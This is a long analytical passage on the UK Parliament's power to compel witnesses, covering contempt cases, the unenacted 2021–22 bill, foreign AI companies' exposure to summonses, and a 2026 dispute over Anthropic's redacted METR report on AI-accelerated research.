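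The Committee of Privileges can examine only what the House refers to it, and its inquiries can take years. In May 2012 the Commons asked its predecessor whether witnesses from News International, Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company, had misled MPs about phone hacking. In *Will they come when you do call for them?*, Evans (2021), a former Commons clerk, explains that the committee waited for several court cases to finish and that the 2015 election then caused further delay. The House admonished two of the witnesses in October 2016. Evans adds that the 2017 election interrupted the wider inquiry into committees' powers that followed.

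In February 1978 the House resolved to punish contempts as sparingly as possible, and only when essential to protect itself from substantial interference with its work. One missed meeting might not meet that test, so a committee has to show that the absence damaged its inquiry.

### Dominic Cummings, 2018 to 2021

Dominic Cummings ran Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. In March 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited him to give evidence to its inquiry into disinformation and "fake news", because other witnesses had made allegations about how Vote Leave used data. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, described what happened next in a Commons debate that June (Hansard, 2018).

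Cummings first suggested that he might come in July, then said he would not appear until two regulators, the Electoral Commission and the Information Commissioner, had finished their investigations. The committee asked both whether his evidence would interfere with their work, and both said they would welcome it. The committee then summoned him. He refused to attend on the date in the summons and would not discuss others.

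In a letter of 11 May, Cummings told the committee "you have no powers to compel my attendance". In an email he wrote, "I'm calling your bluff." He also wrote that he would not come even if the committee sent "characters in fancy dress to hand me papers".

The committee reported Cummings to the House on 5 June. Two days later the Commons ordered him to promise, by 6pm on 11 June, that he would appear by 20 June. Collins believed this was the first such motion since 1920. The government supported it, and Pete Wishart, another committee chair, was "pretty certain" that Cummings would now give in.

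He did not, and on 28 June the House referred him to the Committee of Privileges after a debate lasting only minutes (Hansard, 2018). That committee also invited him to speak to it, and he declined. Its report, *Conduct of Mr Dominic Cummings* (2019), came out on 27 March 2019, nine months after the referral. On 2 April the House agreed that he had committed contempt by disobeying first the committee and then the House, and it admonished him.

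Cummings had reasons for refusing to appear, though not strong ones. He said he couldn't make the committee's dates and that the Electoral Commission's inquiry raised legal issues. He also said his offer to testify remained open if everyone involved was under oath, according to BBC News' *Vote Leave's Dominic Cummings 'in contempt of Parliament'*. In the April debate, the Conservative MP George Eustice argued that it was not unreasonable to ask to wait until the Electoral Commission had finished (Hansard, 2019).

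Collins answered that Arron Banks of Leave.EU, a rival campaign, had been in a similar position, and the committee had agreed not to ask him about matters under investigation. The committee had also summoned Alexander Nix, the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, on the same day as Cummings. Nix came, although he was under investigation himself and so had much better grounds for staying away. The Committee of Privileges found no evidence that Cummings was at significant risk of prosecution.

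On 24 July 2019, less than four months after the admonishment, an MP complained in Hansard's *Point of order* (2019) that it would be a disgrace to reward Cummings with a post as senior adviser to the incoming Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. Cummings got the job, and in May 2021, after leaving Downing Street, he voluntarily gave a different committee seven hours of evidence on the government's handling of Covid-19. Jones and Ludlam, in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, note that the contempt finding had not stopped him from cooperating "when it suited him".

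The process against Cummings took a year and produced a reprimand but no evidence, though it worked about as well as it can. The government backed the committee at each vote, the Speaker gave every motion priority and no general election intervened. *Enforcing against Contempts of Parliament a modest proposal*, law professor Howarth's submission to the Committee of Privileges, concludes that merely admonishing people is not an effective deterrent. The reprimand did not deter Cummings, because the only person whose disapproval could have lost him a job did not mind.

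### When pressure was enough

Cummings is unusual, though. Most people who resist at first eventually turn up, and committees have sometimes got a good deal out of them.

In January 1992 the Commons Social Security Committee, which was investigating how pension funds operated, wanted to question the sons of Robert Maxwell, the late newspaper owner whose companies had plundered their employees' pensions. The brothers were reluctant to attend, so the House summoned them with a Speaker's warrant, a formal document that the Serjeant at Arms serves in person. In principle, the Serjeant can call on the police for help in serving one. According to the House of Commons Information Office in 2010, this was the last time the House used a warrant to summon witnesses.

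Rupert Murdoch and his son James agreed to discuss phone hacking in 2011 only after the culture committee summoned them. Hilary Benn, who then chaired the Commons committee on leaving the European Union, recalled in 2018 that an official took the summons to Wapping, in east London.

Mike Ashley, founder of the retailer Sports Direct, was more combative. In 2016 the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee, a predecessor of the BIST Committee, invited him to answer questions about his workers' pay and conditions. When he declined, it summoned him to appear on 7 June. Fieldfisher's *Declining a select committee invitation* quotes him calling the committee's conduct "an abuse of the parliamentary process" and promising to challenge the order. White, writing before 7 June, thought the committee was relying on the effect a refusal might have on the company's share price. Ashley gave in and agreed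 to answer questions.

Sir Philip Green, the former owner of the collapsed department store chain BHS, also resisted before he appeared before the Work and Pensions Committee. BHS had left a shortfall in its pension fund. Benger told the Committee of Privileges that the committee had challenged Green's approach to the pensions and had, in its chair's account, eventually secured £350 million. If the chair was even partly right about the committee's influence on Green, public questioning achieved something its formal powers could not, because no committee can order anyone to pay into a pension fund.

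These men all had something to lose by refusing. The Murdochs and Ashley ran large companies whose investors and customers were watching, and Green's reputation was already suffering. That risk seems to matter more than the form of the order. Cummings received the same kind of summons as Ashley, followed by an order from the whole House, but he obeyed neither.

### Fines and prison

The House once had harsher penalties, including fines. The last person it fined was Thomas White, who had caused the MP Henry Chowne to be arrested. The fine was £1,000, a very large sum at the time, but White had already gone into hiding.

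Accounts differ about the year because the calendar has changed. The Journal entry is from 6 February 1667 by modern reckoning, but England then began each new year on 25 March, so it was still 1666 at the time. Erskine May uses 1666, according to the Strathspey Herald's *Fine witnesses who mislead select committees, MP urges*.

The last outsider the Commons imprisoned was Charles Grissell, in 1880. He had claimed that, for a couple of thousand pounds, he could influence a committee considering a bill for a bridge near the Tower of London, and he then evaded the Speaker's warrant for his arrest. The House last fined someone in 1666. Jones and Ludlam reverse the two dates, saying that the House fined people until 1880 and imprisoned them only until 1666.

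His case also exposed a weakness in the Commons' power to imprison, which lasted only until prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session. Hansard records that Grissell went to Newgate prison on 14 August 1879 and was released the next day because the session had ended. MPs had to take up his case again the following March. In that second debate, also recorded in Hansard, a speaker pointed out that the House of Lords could imprison an offender for a fixed term. The House of Lords also has a theoretical power to fine, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Inside the funny world of 'contempt of Parliament'*.

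Charles Bradlaugh, who had refused to take the oath of allegiance, spent a night in a room in the Clock Tower that June. His detention came after Grissell's, but Bradlaugh was an MP. The House still has much more freedom to discipline its own members, whom it can suspend or expel, than to punish anyone else.

Official sources disagree about whether these powers still exist. The House of Commons Information Office stated in 2010 that the House no longer had the right to imprison. In 2019, Benger told MPs that, as far as he knew, Erskine May's editors believed the House still had the powers to fine and imprison. Hutton, one of those editors, agreed at the same hearing, but only "on a theoretical level". The power to fine is more doubtful, because the judge Lord Mansfield denied in 1762 that the Commons had it, and the House has not tried to reclaim it.

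Human rights law is the main reason to doubt that the House could use either. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles a person facing punishment to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In a contempt case the House would be complainant, judge and jury, and the MPs voting would include members of the committee that the witness had offended. Gordon and Street conclude that any power for Parliament to impose its own penalties may well breach the Convention. If the courts did the job instead, judges might have to examine proceedings in Parliament, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids them to question.

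Hutton thought it very doubtful that the police would act on a Speaker's warrant to arrest a witness today, because they work within ordinary statute law and would want its protection. When Sir Christopher Chope, a member of the committee, suggested that the police would then be in contempt of Parliament themselves, Hutton accepted that "notionally" they probably would be.

Admonishment is the only penalty left, and the House has made it milder. The Speaker used to rebuke offenders in person as they stood at the Bar of the House, the line that marks the edge of the chamber. The last non-member rebuked this way was John Junor of the Sunday Express, in January 1957, for an article that cast doubt on MPs' honour. In Cummings's case, the Committee of Privileges recommended that the Clerk of the House simply inform him of the resolution.

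### Witnesses who come but do not answer

A witness's duty to answer a committee's questions is separate from the duty to attend, and much harder to enforce. Refusing to answer can be a contempt, as can staying away, but the House of Commons Information Office describes a refusal to answer as "more complicated" and says the House would have to look to precedent.

Lawyers disagree about how far a witness's duty to answer questions goes. Gordon and Street argue that Erskine May is wrong to state that witnesses can't refuse to answer even when they have every reason to protect themselves. Someone facing a criminal investigation, for instance, may have good reason to say nothing. According to UK Parliament, the Committee of Privileges deliberately left any requirement to answer questions out of its 2021 proposals for enforcing committees' powers.

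Few company witnesses refuse outright. They are more likely to talk without answering, or to say that they do not have the information. In January 2025 a representative of Shein, the online fashion retailer, appeared before the Business and Trade Committee to discuss labour rights in its operations. Jones and Ludlam recount that Liam Byrne told her that her reluctance to answer basic questions had "frankly, bordered on contempt of the Committee". He complained that she could not even tell MPs what Shein's products were made from, and said the company had given them "almost zero confidence in the integrity of your supply chains".

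Byrne said the witness had come close to contempt, but this was his opinion, since only the House can find someone in contempt. It would be hard to say where contempt begins. Anyone can see whether a witness attended, but MPs may disagree about whether a long answer was evasive, and a witness who does not know something is not refusing to answer.

The same goes for a policy executive who replies that he would have to ask the safety team. The committee could summon someone from that team, if they are in the UK, or order the company to produce the test results. Byrne's threat of contempt would be stronger in either case, because everyone could see much more clearly what the committee had asked for and whether it had received it.

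### Why companies still come

Hutton told the Committee of Privileges that the real sanctions are social. People want to be "of good standing", and those with a public position feel considerable pressure to obey a committee of the elected House. Some also risk trouble with their regulators. Jenkin suggested in 2021 that Rupert Murdoch had come partly to protect his reputation and partly because he was a broadcaster whose licence from the regulator Ofcom was at stake.

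Jones and Ludlam give companies similar advice from a lawyer's point of view. Refusing to appear is likely to create a news story, while a cooperative, well-prepared appearance often gets no coverage. Attending does not guarantee this, though. Shein attended its hearing and still got worse publicity than many firms get by declining.

Companies also come because they want to influence policy. Jones and Ludlam describe a hearing at which pharmaceutical and other life sciences companies gave evidence just before the science minister. Andrew George, one of the MPs, said that ministers would be there in ten minutes and asked the companies, "What should we be pressing them to do?"

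The four AI companies had much the same opportunity in October 2026, when officials were due to give evidence after them and government policy was still undecided. A company that stayed away would have left its rivals to describe good regulation. These incentives bring in a company that sells to the British public and wants a say in British law. They work less well on an individual with no such stake, and do little to make anyone hand over an embarrassing document.

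In the 2018 debate on Cummings, Benn worried that if one witness got away with refusing, "it might catch on with others". So far, refusing has not caught on among large companies. Shein appeared in 2025, and the four AI companies appeared in 2026 without a summons.

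## Proposals to make refusal a criminal offence

Two joint committees of MPs and peers have considered whether an Act of Parliament should back up the power to summon witnesses. The first recommended legislation in 1999. According to *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*, it wanted unlimited fines but no prison sentences, and it seemed to favour leaving both trial and punishment to the courts. The second opposed legislation in 2013. In Evans's summary, it thought Parliament just needed to be more assertive about the powers it already claimed.

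The disagreement was about the role of the courts. Parliament claims the sole right to run its own affairs, which lawyers call exclusive cognisance. A court trying someone for defying a committee might end up judging the committee's conduct, although Article IX of the Bill of Rights protects parliamentary proceedings from the courts. But if Parliament kept the courts out, it would have to go back to punishing people itself, which raises human rights problems.

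In October 2016, the Commons asked the Committee of Privileges to look at the problem again. In May 2021, the committee proposed legislation to create a new criminal offence. It rejected doing nothing because witnesses now knew they could safely ignore a summons, and it rejected reasserting the old powers through the House's own rules because the House cannot give itself new powers over outsiders by passing a resolution.

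### How the offence would work

The 2021 draft bill had one operative clause, which Rozenberg reproduced in full in *Keep politics out of the courts*. The clause would make it an offence to fail "without reasonable excuse" to comply with a summons from a Commons select committee to attend and answer questions or to provide information or documents. Merely declining an invitation would remain lawful.

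The Speaker would certify in writing that the person had not complied, and the court would have to accept the certificate as conclusive. The court would then decide whether the defendant had a reasonable excuse. If not, it could impose up to two years in prison, a fine or both. In deciding on the excuse and the sentence, the court could consider the "nature and purpose" of the summons but no other aspect of the committee's proceedings.

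Senior judges were not sure this would work. At a Committee of Privileges hearing in October 2021 (*Oral evidence*, 2021), the legal journalist Rozenberg read out a letter from Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales. Burnett thought it at least "unusual" for a certificate to settle a fact that a court would normally decide itself. He added that judging someone's excuse might well draw a court into matters that Article IX protects. Rozenberg said Scotland's most senior judge was more accommodating.

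Tom Hickman, a law professor at University College London, suggested a way round this at the same hearing. A witness who thought a summons improper would have to challenge it quickly by judicial review, and would win only if the committee had acted irrationally or broken a formal requirement. After that, the witness could not reopen the question at a criminal trial, where the only excuses allowed would be practical ones, such as having been out of the country. Planning enforcement notices already work in much the same way. Under Hickman's proposal, a jury would not have to decide whether an inquiry was legitimate, but a rich witness could use the extra proceedings to cause delay.

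The committee proposed safeguards that would apply before a case reached court. Another committee would need approval to use the power, probably from the Committee of Privileges itself. Reluctant witnesses would also get several chances to change their minds, though Rozenberg pointed out that the draft bill did not mention this.

Evans wanted more protection for witnesses whose reputation or livelihood was at stake. He argued in his memorandum that a committee should tell them in advance what it might accuse them of, show them the evidence, let them defend themselves, and warn them of any damaging findings it planned to publish. He thought this would also make it hard for a committee to summon somebody on impulse.

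### What changed in 2022, and what the bill left out

The committee published a revised bill in June 2022, which it described in the Committee of Privileges' *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022). It made two main changes:

- The maximum prison sentence fell from two years to six months.
- The Speaker, not the select committee, would issue the summons.

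The shorter sentence addressed a complaint from Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House, who had called two years "entirely disproportionate" for failing to appear. The Speaker's new role was probably the more important change, because a committee would have to persuade someone outside its inquiry before the criminal law could apply.

The committee also clarified that giving unsatisfactory answers would not be an offence, which the 2021 wording had left in doubt. Rozenberg read the duty to provide "information" as covering a witness who turned up and refused to answer, but Chris Bryant, who chaired the committee, said it had not intended this. The committee asked the Liaison Committee to draw up a protocol on the fair treatment of witnesses.

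The report was unanimous, an achievement given who was on the committee. Sir Bernard Jenkin had joined the 2013 joint committee determined to get statutory powers, but changed his mind after hearing the evidence. Nine years later he presented the case for legislation to MPs.

The bill did not cover several groups and several kinds of bad behaviour. The committee did not want new powers over ministers or peers, and Bryant argued that each House can already discipline its own members. Evans agreed, but on the practical ground that any government would oppose a bill that covered its own ministers. He would also have left out civil servants, since ministers answer for them.

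The bill's omission of false evidence is stranger, because the inquiry had grown out of the phone-hacking case, in which witnesses attended and misled MPs. But to convict someone of lying to a committee, a court would have to examine the MPs' questions and the witness's answers, so it could hardly avoid questioning parliamentary proceedings. The omission meant that the bill put an executive who stayed away at greater risk than one who attended and misled the committee, even though misleading it may do more harm to an inquiry into AI safety.

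### The case against

Rozenberg preferred to do nothing. He thought committees got good information because witnesses cooperated, and that the threat of prison would make witnesses cautious and lead them to bring lawyers. He thought it better to respond to a refusal by "empty-chairing" the witness, meaning holding the hearing with a vacant seat in their place.

He also gave the committee a difficult example, in which MPs summon a chief executive to find out who was responsible for a company's failure. The chief executive has no direct knowledge of it and, for commercial reasons, doesn't want to name the executive who does, who has left with a pay-off and a non-disclosure agreement. To decide whether the chief executive had a reasonable excuse for staying away, a court might have to work out what the committee really wanted, which the bill would forbid. Bryant replied that committees and companies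 settle such problems amicably all the time. That is true of companies that want to help, but the bill was meant for companies that don't.

Alex Horne, a barrister and former adviser to two Lords committees, was more worried about fairness. In Prospect's *Should select committees be able to compel attendance?* (2021), he argued that committees are political bodies, employ few lawyers with the relevant expertise, and sometimes have chairs who want publicity. A witness cannot appeal against a committee's conclusions or sue over a defamatory one. Horne asked whether witnesses would have a right not to incriminate themselves or would have to hand over confidential legal advice. He thought committees would do better to spend their time on ministers and regulators.

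Former Commons clerk Mark Hutton doubted that the power would stay unused. He noted that Parliament had passed the Recall of MPs Act 2015 expecting that nobody would need it, but it was then used three times in six months. He also said that an early acquittal would give later witnesses a "get out of jail free" card.

Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, described how such an acquittal might happen. Giving evidence to the Committee of Privileges in November 2021 (*Oral evidence*, 2021), he imagined a defendant who said he had stayed away because he had seen MPs bully an earlier witness. To test that excuse, the court would have to examine how the committee had treated that witness. Judge also reminded MPs that juries need not give reasons, and that one had acquitted noisy demonstrators whose defence was, in effect, that they were saving the world.

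### The replies

Evans thought opponents of a new offence were exaggerating. Almost all contact between committees and witnesses consists of a phone call and some negotiation over dates, and he did not expect the offence to change that. He told the committee that an acquittal would not be a constitutional disaster. He also expected chairs to behave better with real power, because without it committees can do little except grandstand.

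Although Lord Judge warned about trials, he too did not expect the power to deter ordinary witnesses. He suspected that the questioning of Dr Kelly, the weapons expert who appeared before MPs in 2003, had deterred more people than any new power would.

Others objected to treating the Bill of Rights as untouchable. The legal writer Nicholas Reed Langen, whom Evans quotes, argued that its principles "are not immutable" and that to do nothing was "to accept the neutering of Parliament". Hickman found it hard to see why Parliament had given similar powers to the Scottish Parliament, and even to the commissioner of Letchworth Garden City, but was so nervous about taking them itself. Jenkin answered that those bodies exist by statute and Westminster does not, which explains how the difference arose but is a weak reason to keep it.

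The fear that a penalty would discourage witnesses in general seems overdone, since people who would have come anyway have little reason to worry about being punished for not coming. Delay is the more serious objection. When Jenkin asked how long Rupert Murdoch could have fought a summons under the proposed system, Rozenberg answered, "a very long time".

### Public inquiries and other legislatures

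The table compares Westminster with bodies that have stronger powers. The penalties for the devolved and overseas parliaments come from Evans's memorandum, except those for the US Congress.

| Body | Who deals with a refusal | Maximum penalty | Check before compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons now | The House | Admonishment | None outside the committee |
| House of Commons under the 2022 draft bill | The courts | Fine or six months in prison | Speaker issues the summons |
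| UK statutory public inquiry | The courts | Fine or prison; the High Court can also order attendance | None outside the inquiry |
| Scottish Parliament and Welsh Senedd | The courts | £5,000 fine or 51 weeks in prison | Not covered by Evans |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | The courts | £5,000 fine or three months in prison | Not covered by Evans |
| Australian Parliament | Parliament; a court collects fines | A$5,000 fine (A$25,000 for a company) or six months in prison | Not covered by Evans |
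| New Zealand Parliament | The House; the courts enforce the fine | NZ$1,000 fine | Speaker must find the evidence necessary and other routes exhausted |
| Irish parliament | The courts | €500,000 fine, five years in prison or both | Consent of a procedure committee |
| US Congress | The courts, once Congress refers the case to prosecutors | Fine and 12 months in prison | Varies by committee |

Evans found no case in which any of the parliaments he examined had used its penalties, and no serious conflict between those parliaments and the courts. He compared the powers to a nuclear deterrent, which works if nobody has to use it, but accepted that disuse could equally mean the powers were redundant. The record is still some evidence against the prediction that committees would rush to prosecute people.

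Two other cases support his side less well. In the United States, as Jones and Ludlam note, committees use subpoenas (their version of a summons) against private individuals every day. While Bryant's committee was taking evidence, Congress was pursuing Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, for defying one. Hutton cited the Kerins case in Ireland, which he said was partly about a committee going beyond its remit. Nobody at Westminster polices how a committee interprets its remit, but Hutton thought that once a refusal could lead to a trial, a witness would have a reasonable excuse for refusing if the committee had exceeded its remit.

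British public inquiries are the best evidence of what compulsion can do. Under section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005, an inquiry's chair can order someone to attend or to produce documents. Section 35 makes it an offence to disobey without reasonable excuse. Section 36 lets the inquiry take the matter to the High Court, which can enforce the order as if it were the court's own.

Jones and Ludlam describe how the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing used this last route against a friend of the bomber who had ignored its requests. The court ordered him to attend. The police arrested him at Manchester airport on suspicion of trying to leave the country and took him to the hearing, where he faced cross-examination. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire used a court order to demand a full response from a former adviser at a cladding manufacturer.

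The 2021 draft bill had no equivalent to section 36 of the Inquiries Act. It would have let a court punish a witness for failing to attend, but not send the police to fetch them. The bill therefore copied the part of the Act that is less useful to a committee seeking an answer.

### No bill followed

In the House of Commons' *Committee of Privileges* (2022), the Labour front bench, then in opposition, welcomed the report. Jenkin told MPs he suspected the government would struggle to find time for the bill. He also said that committees should not behave like "some kangaroo court", and that the courts would be unlikely to cooperate if they did.

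Rees-Mogg had already set three conditions for legislation. It must not affect exclusive cognisance (Parliament's sole right to regulate its own affairs), it must work better than the existing system, and the committee must produce figures showing how many witnesses had refused. The first would be almost impossible to meet, because trying the offence would give a court some say over those affairs. The third was also awkward, because Bryant and Jenkin both accepted that the number of refusals was very small. Rees-Mogg denied that the government was predisposed to resist a bill, but Bryant told him twice that his conditions amounted to a no.

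The UK Government published its formal reply, *Government response to the Committee of Privileges report* (2022), on 7 October 2022, nearly four months after the report. No bill followed. The committee's inquiry closed on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the general election. According to Jones and Ludlam, neither the Conservatives nor Labour had taken the proposals forward by March 2026.

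The nearest thing to a later move is the review of select committees' core tasks that Byrne is leading. In its call for evidence in September 2026, the Liaison Committee asked whether parliamentary privilege needs amending so that members of the public can give "free and truthful testimony", but not whether committees should be able to force anyone to testify. The review was still at an early stage at the start of December, and the Liaison Committee's *Core Tasks of Select Committees* listed the first hearings for 3 December. Dominic Cummings, whose defiance had done much to revive the subject, gave evidence to a Lords committee on 14 October for the inquiry *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026).

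### An AI executive who ignores a summons

Suppose the 2022 bill had become law, and the BIST Committee invited the head of safety testing at a frontier AI company, who lives in London, to answer questions. She declines, which is not unlawful, and the company offers a policy executive in her place.

The committee would now have to decide whether it needed her. If it did, it would ask the Speaker for a summons, and he would presumably want to know why a colleague's evidence wouldn't be enough, whether the committee had offered other dates, and whether it had considered hearing her in private. A committee that had sent the company written questions and received poor answers would have a much better case than one that had only asked for her to appear.

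If a witness ignored a summons and the revised bill kept the 2021 certificate, the Speaker would certify her absence and she could not dispute it in court. Prosecutors would still have to think the case worth bringing. At trial, she would need a reasonable excuse. Illness or a long-booked trip abroad might qualify, but an instruction from her employer probably would not, because the duty to attend would fall on her rather than the company.

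Her lawyers might also argue that the BIST Committee had exceeded its remit, since AISI and AI strategy belong to the Cabinet Office, which another committee shadows. I would not expect that to succeed, because the BIST Committee shadows the department responsible for AI policy.

Defence lawyers might also cite Byrne's treatment of Shein's representative in 2025 and say their client feared the same. The court would then face the problem Lord Judge raised, because it could not weigh that excuse without examining the committee's conduct.

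If the court convicted her, it could fine her or send her to prison for up to six months. The committee would still lack her evidence, and by then the company might have replaced the model the committee wanted to ask about.

A summons for documents might serve the committee better. It could order her to hand over the test results, and sending a colleague to discuss them would not satisfy the order. But the 2021 draft applied only to "an individual", so the committee would have to name a person who held the papers, and could not prosecute the company for withholding them. Australia can fine a company, but A$25,000 is a very small sum for a frontier AI developer.

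A sensible lawyer would probably advise a witness to attend, as Bryant expected, even if she planned to answer "no comment" to every question. Attending and answering that way would not be an offence under the 2022 bill.

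## Companies based abroad and confidential documents

A committee's summons binds only people and papers within the UK. The House of Commons can have an order delivered to a London hotel and can reprimand someone who ignores it, but its officers have no authority in California, and an American court would not enforce the order. A British court hearing a civil case can ask an American court to take evidence from a witness there under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which both countries have joined, but a select committee has no equivalent procedure.

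A committee can summon only people who are in the UK, whatever their nationality. It could summon an American executive during a two-day trip to London, but not a British engineer at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

It is harder to say where a document is located. A test report may be stored on a server in Oregon and opened on a laptop in London, and there seems to be no precedent on which location matters. A committee would be safest naming a person in London who can open the file and ordering them to produce it. This would not work if nobody in London can open it. A British subsidiary usually has no legal right to its American parent's papers, so its manager could truthfully reply that she had nothing to hand over.

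### What this means for each developer

Google DeepMind is the most exposed to a committee's powers of the four companies that appeared in October 2026, because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and many of its researchers work at its London head office. A committee could therefore summon the people who test its models and those who decide what to do about the results, but not the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, in California. It also could not obtain a file that only Alphabet's American staff can open.

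OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. All three have London offices, and a committee could order anyone who works there to attend, including researchers, so it would not have to accept a lobbyist as a witness. But the company decides how much its London staff know. An order to attend would bind Anthropic's UK head, but she may never have seen the test results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can see any results he wants, but he can ignore a letter from the committee.

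Chief executives of AI companies based abroad visit London, and a committee could prepare an order for the next visit. The committee would need to know the dates, and the executive could avoid the order by holding meetings outside the UK.

This makes the law hardest on Google DeepMind, the company with the most staff in Britain. If committees began ordering developers to produce test results, Google DeepMind would have to comply or openly defy them, while its American rivals could say the documents were abroad. That would give Google DeepMind a reason to keep its own documents in California.

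### Zuckerberg, Musk and MacLeod

In March 2018 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited Mark Zuckerberg to give evidence on how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, instead. He took questions for nearly five hours in April, and the committee counted about 40 points that he had not fully answered.

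Damian Collins, the chair, then warned Facebook that the committee would issue a formal summons for the next time Zuckerberg was in the UK. Zuckerberg had already testified to the US Congress, and in May he met leaders of the European Parliament in Brussels and went on to Paris, but he did not come to London.

That November the committee held a joint hearing with politicians from eight other countries and left an empty chair for Zuckerberg. Facebook sent Richard Allan, a policy executive who was also a member of the House of Lords. The committee's final report, in February 2019, accused Zuckerberg of showing contempt for Parliament. This was contempt in the everyday sense, since he had not disobeyed a summons and the House never considered his case. A Canadian parliamentary committee went further that year and formally summoned him and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to Ottawa, but neither went.

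In November 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms, after false claims online had contributed to riots in England that summer. Its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, wanted to question Elon Musk as the owner of X. Newspapers reported that MPs would "summon" him, although the committee could not have compelled him to attend while he was in the United States. Musk replied on X that the MPs would be summoned to America to explain their censorship and their threats to American citizens.

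X sent Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs director, to the committee's hearing in February 2025. MPs could ask him about the company's policies, but he could hardly account for Musk's own posts, which had been part of the controversy.

Both men therefore avoided questioning at little cost, though both companies still sent somebody.

Stronger powers would not have solved the problem, as the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal shows. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. The inquiry had the full powers of the Inquiries Act. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former general counsel, gave it a written statement, but in June 2024 MacLeod, who lived in Australia, declined to give oral evidence. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, took her off the timetable. Jones and Ludlam quote him as concluding that he had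 "no adequate means of compelling Ms MacLeod to attend".

Williams could manage without MacLeod because he had what he called "a considerable amount of disclosure" on the matters she had dealt with. The inquiry had obtained the documents from organisations in Britain, so it could use them to trace much of what she had done. Collins's committee had no such documents when Zuckerberg did not appear, though it soon obtained some.

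### The Six4Three papers

Six4Three was a small American company that made an app called Pikinis, which searched the photos of a user's Facebook friends for pictures of them in swimwear. The app stopped working in 2015, when Facebook cut off outside developers' access to data about users' friends, and Six4Three sued Facebook in California. Facebook had to give Six4Three internal emails for the case, and the court sealed them, so Six4Three could not show them to anyone else.

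Collins's committee knew about the emails, and when it learned in November 2018 that Ted Kramer, Six4Three's founder, was in London on business, it ordered him to hand them over. He resisted at first because obeying meant disobeying the Californian court. The Serjeant at Arms's office then sent someone to his hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline. When Kramer missed it, officials escorted him to Parliament, where he was told he risked a fine or even prison. He later told the court that he had panicked, searched his laptop for relevant files, copied them onto a USB stick and given it to Collins.

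Facebook asked the committee to return the documents unread. On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages of them. They showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix, keep special access to data after it had restricted other developers. In one exchange a colleague proposed cutting off Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook complained that Six4Three had selected the documents to suit its lawsuit and that they were misleading without context. That was a reasonable warning about how to read them, but nobody suggested they were forgeries.

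Parliamentary privilege made publication possible. The Californian order did not bind the House of Commons, and Facebook could not sue the committee in Britain for publishing the papers. Gordon and Street had pointed out six years earlier that privilege places no limit on what a committee may ask or publish, even if the answer is confidential or damages the witness's existing legal relationships. Kramer's case closely fits that description. The judge in California called what had happened unconscionable and ordered him to give up his laptop for forensic examination, and the committee could not help him there.

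The rest was mostly luck, because the one person willing or frightened enough to hand over the papers was staying in a London hotel with the files, and the committee knew he was there. He was also suing Facebook and had no wish to protect it, which is why Facebook's lawyers doubted that he had been coerced. An employee would have called the company's lawyers, who would have told him that the Commons had not imprisoned a non-member since the 19th century.

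An AI company can guard against a repeat of the Kramer case by not letting staff carry sensitive files abroad. Many already restrict such files to prevent espionage. A committee's best chance of another such case is probably a lawsuit between two developers, or between a developer and a former executive, in which someone outside the company lawfully holds its papers and then travels to Britain.

### The redacted report on Anthropic

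The BIST Committee's own dispute over documents began with a report that Anthropic had invited. Two days after the October hearing, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

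By then, METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) lists what METR had access to between 12 August and 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

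Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. They judged that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) adds that METR saw a substantial risk of further acceleration.

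The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

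An earlier Anthropic document shows that a public version can omit important information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

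Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for the complete report within a week, or an explanation of each redaction. Three days later, he raised the matter with Prime Minister Burnham and asked whether the labs would go along with the government's new principles, which included transparency. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the labs directly, including Anthropic, and that some people there wanted governments to intervene (Byrne's transcript). He did not say whether anyone in Downing Street had seen the missing evidence.

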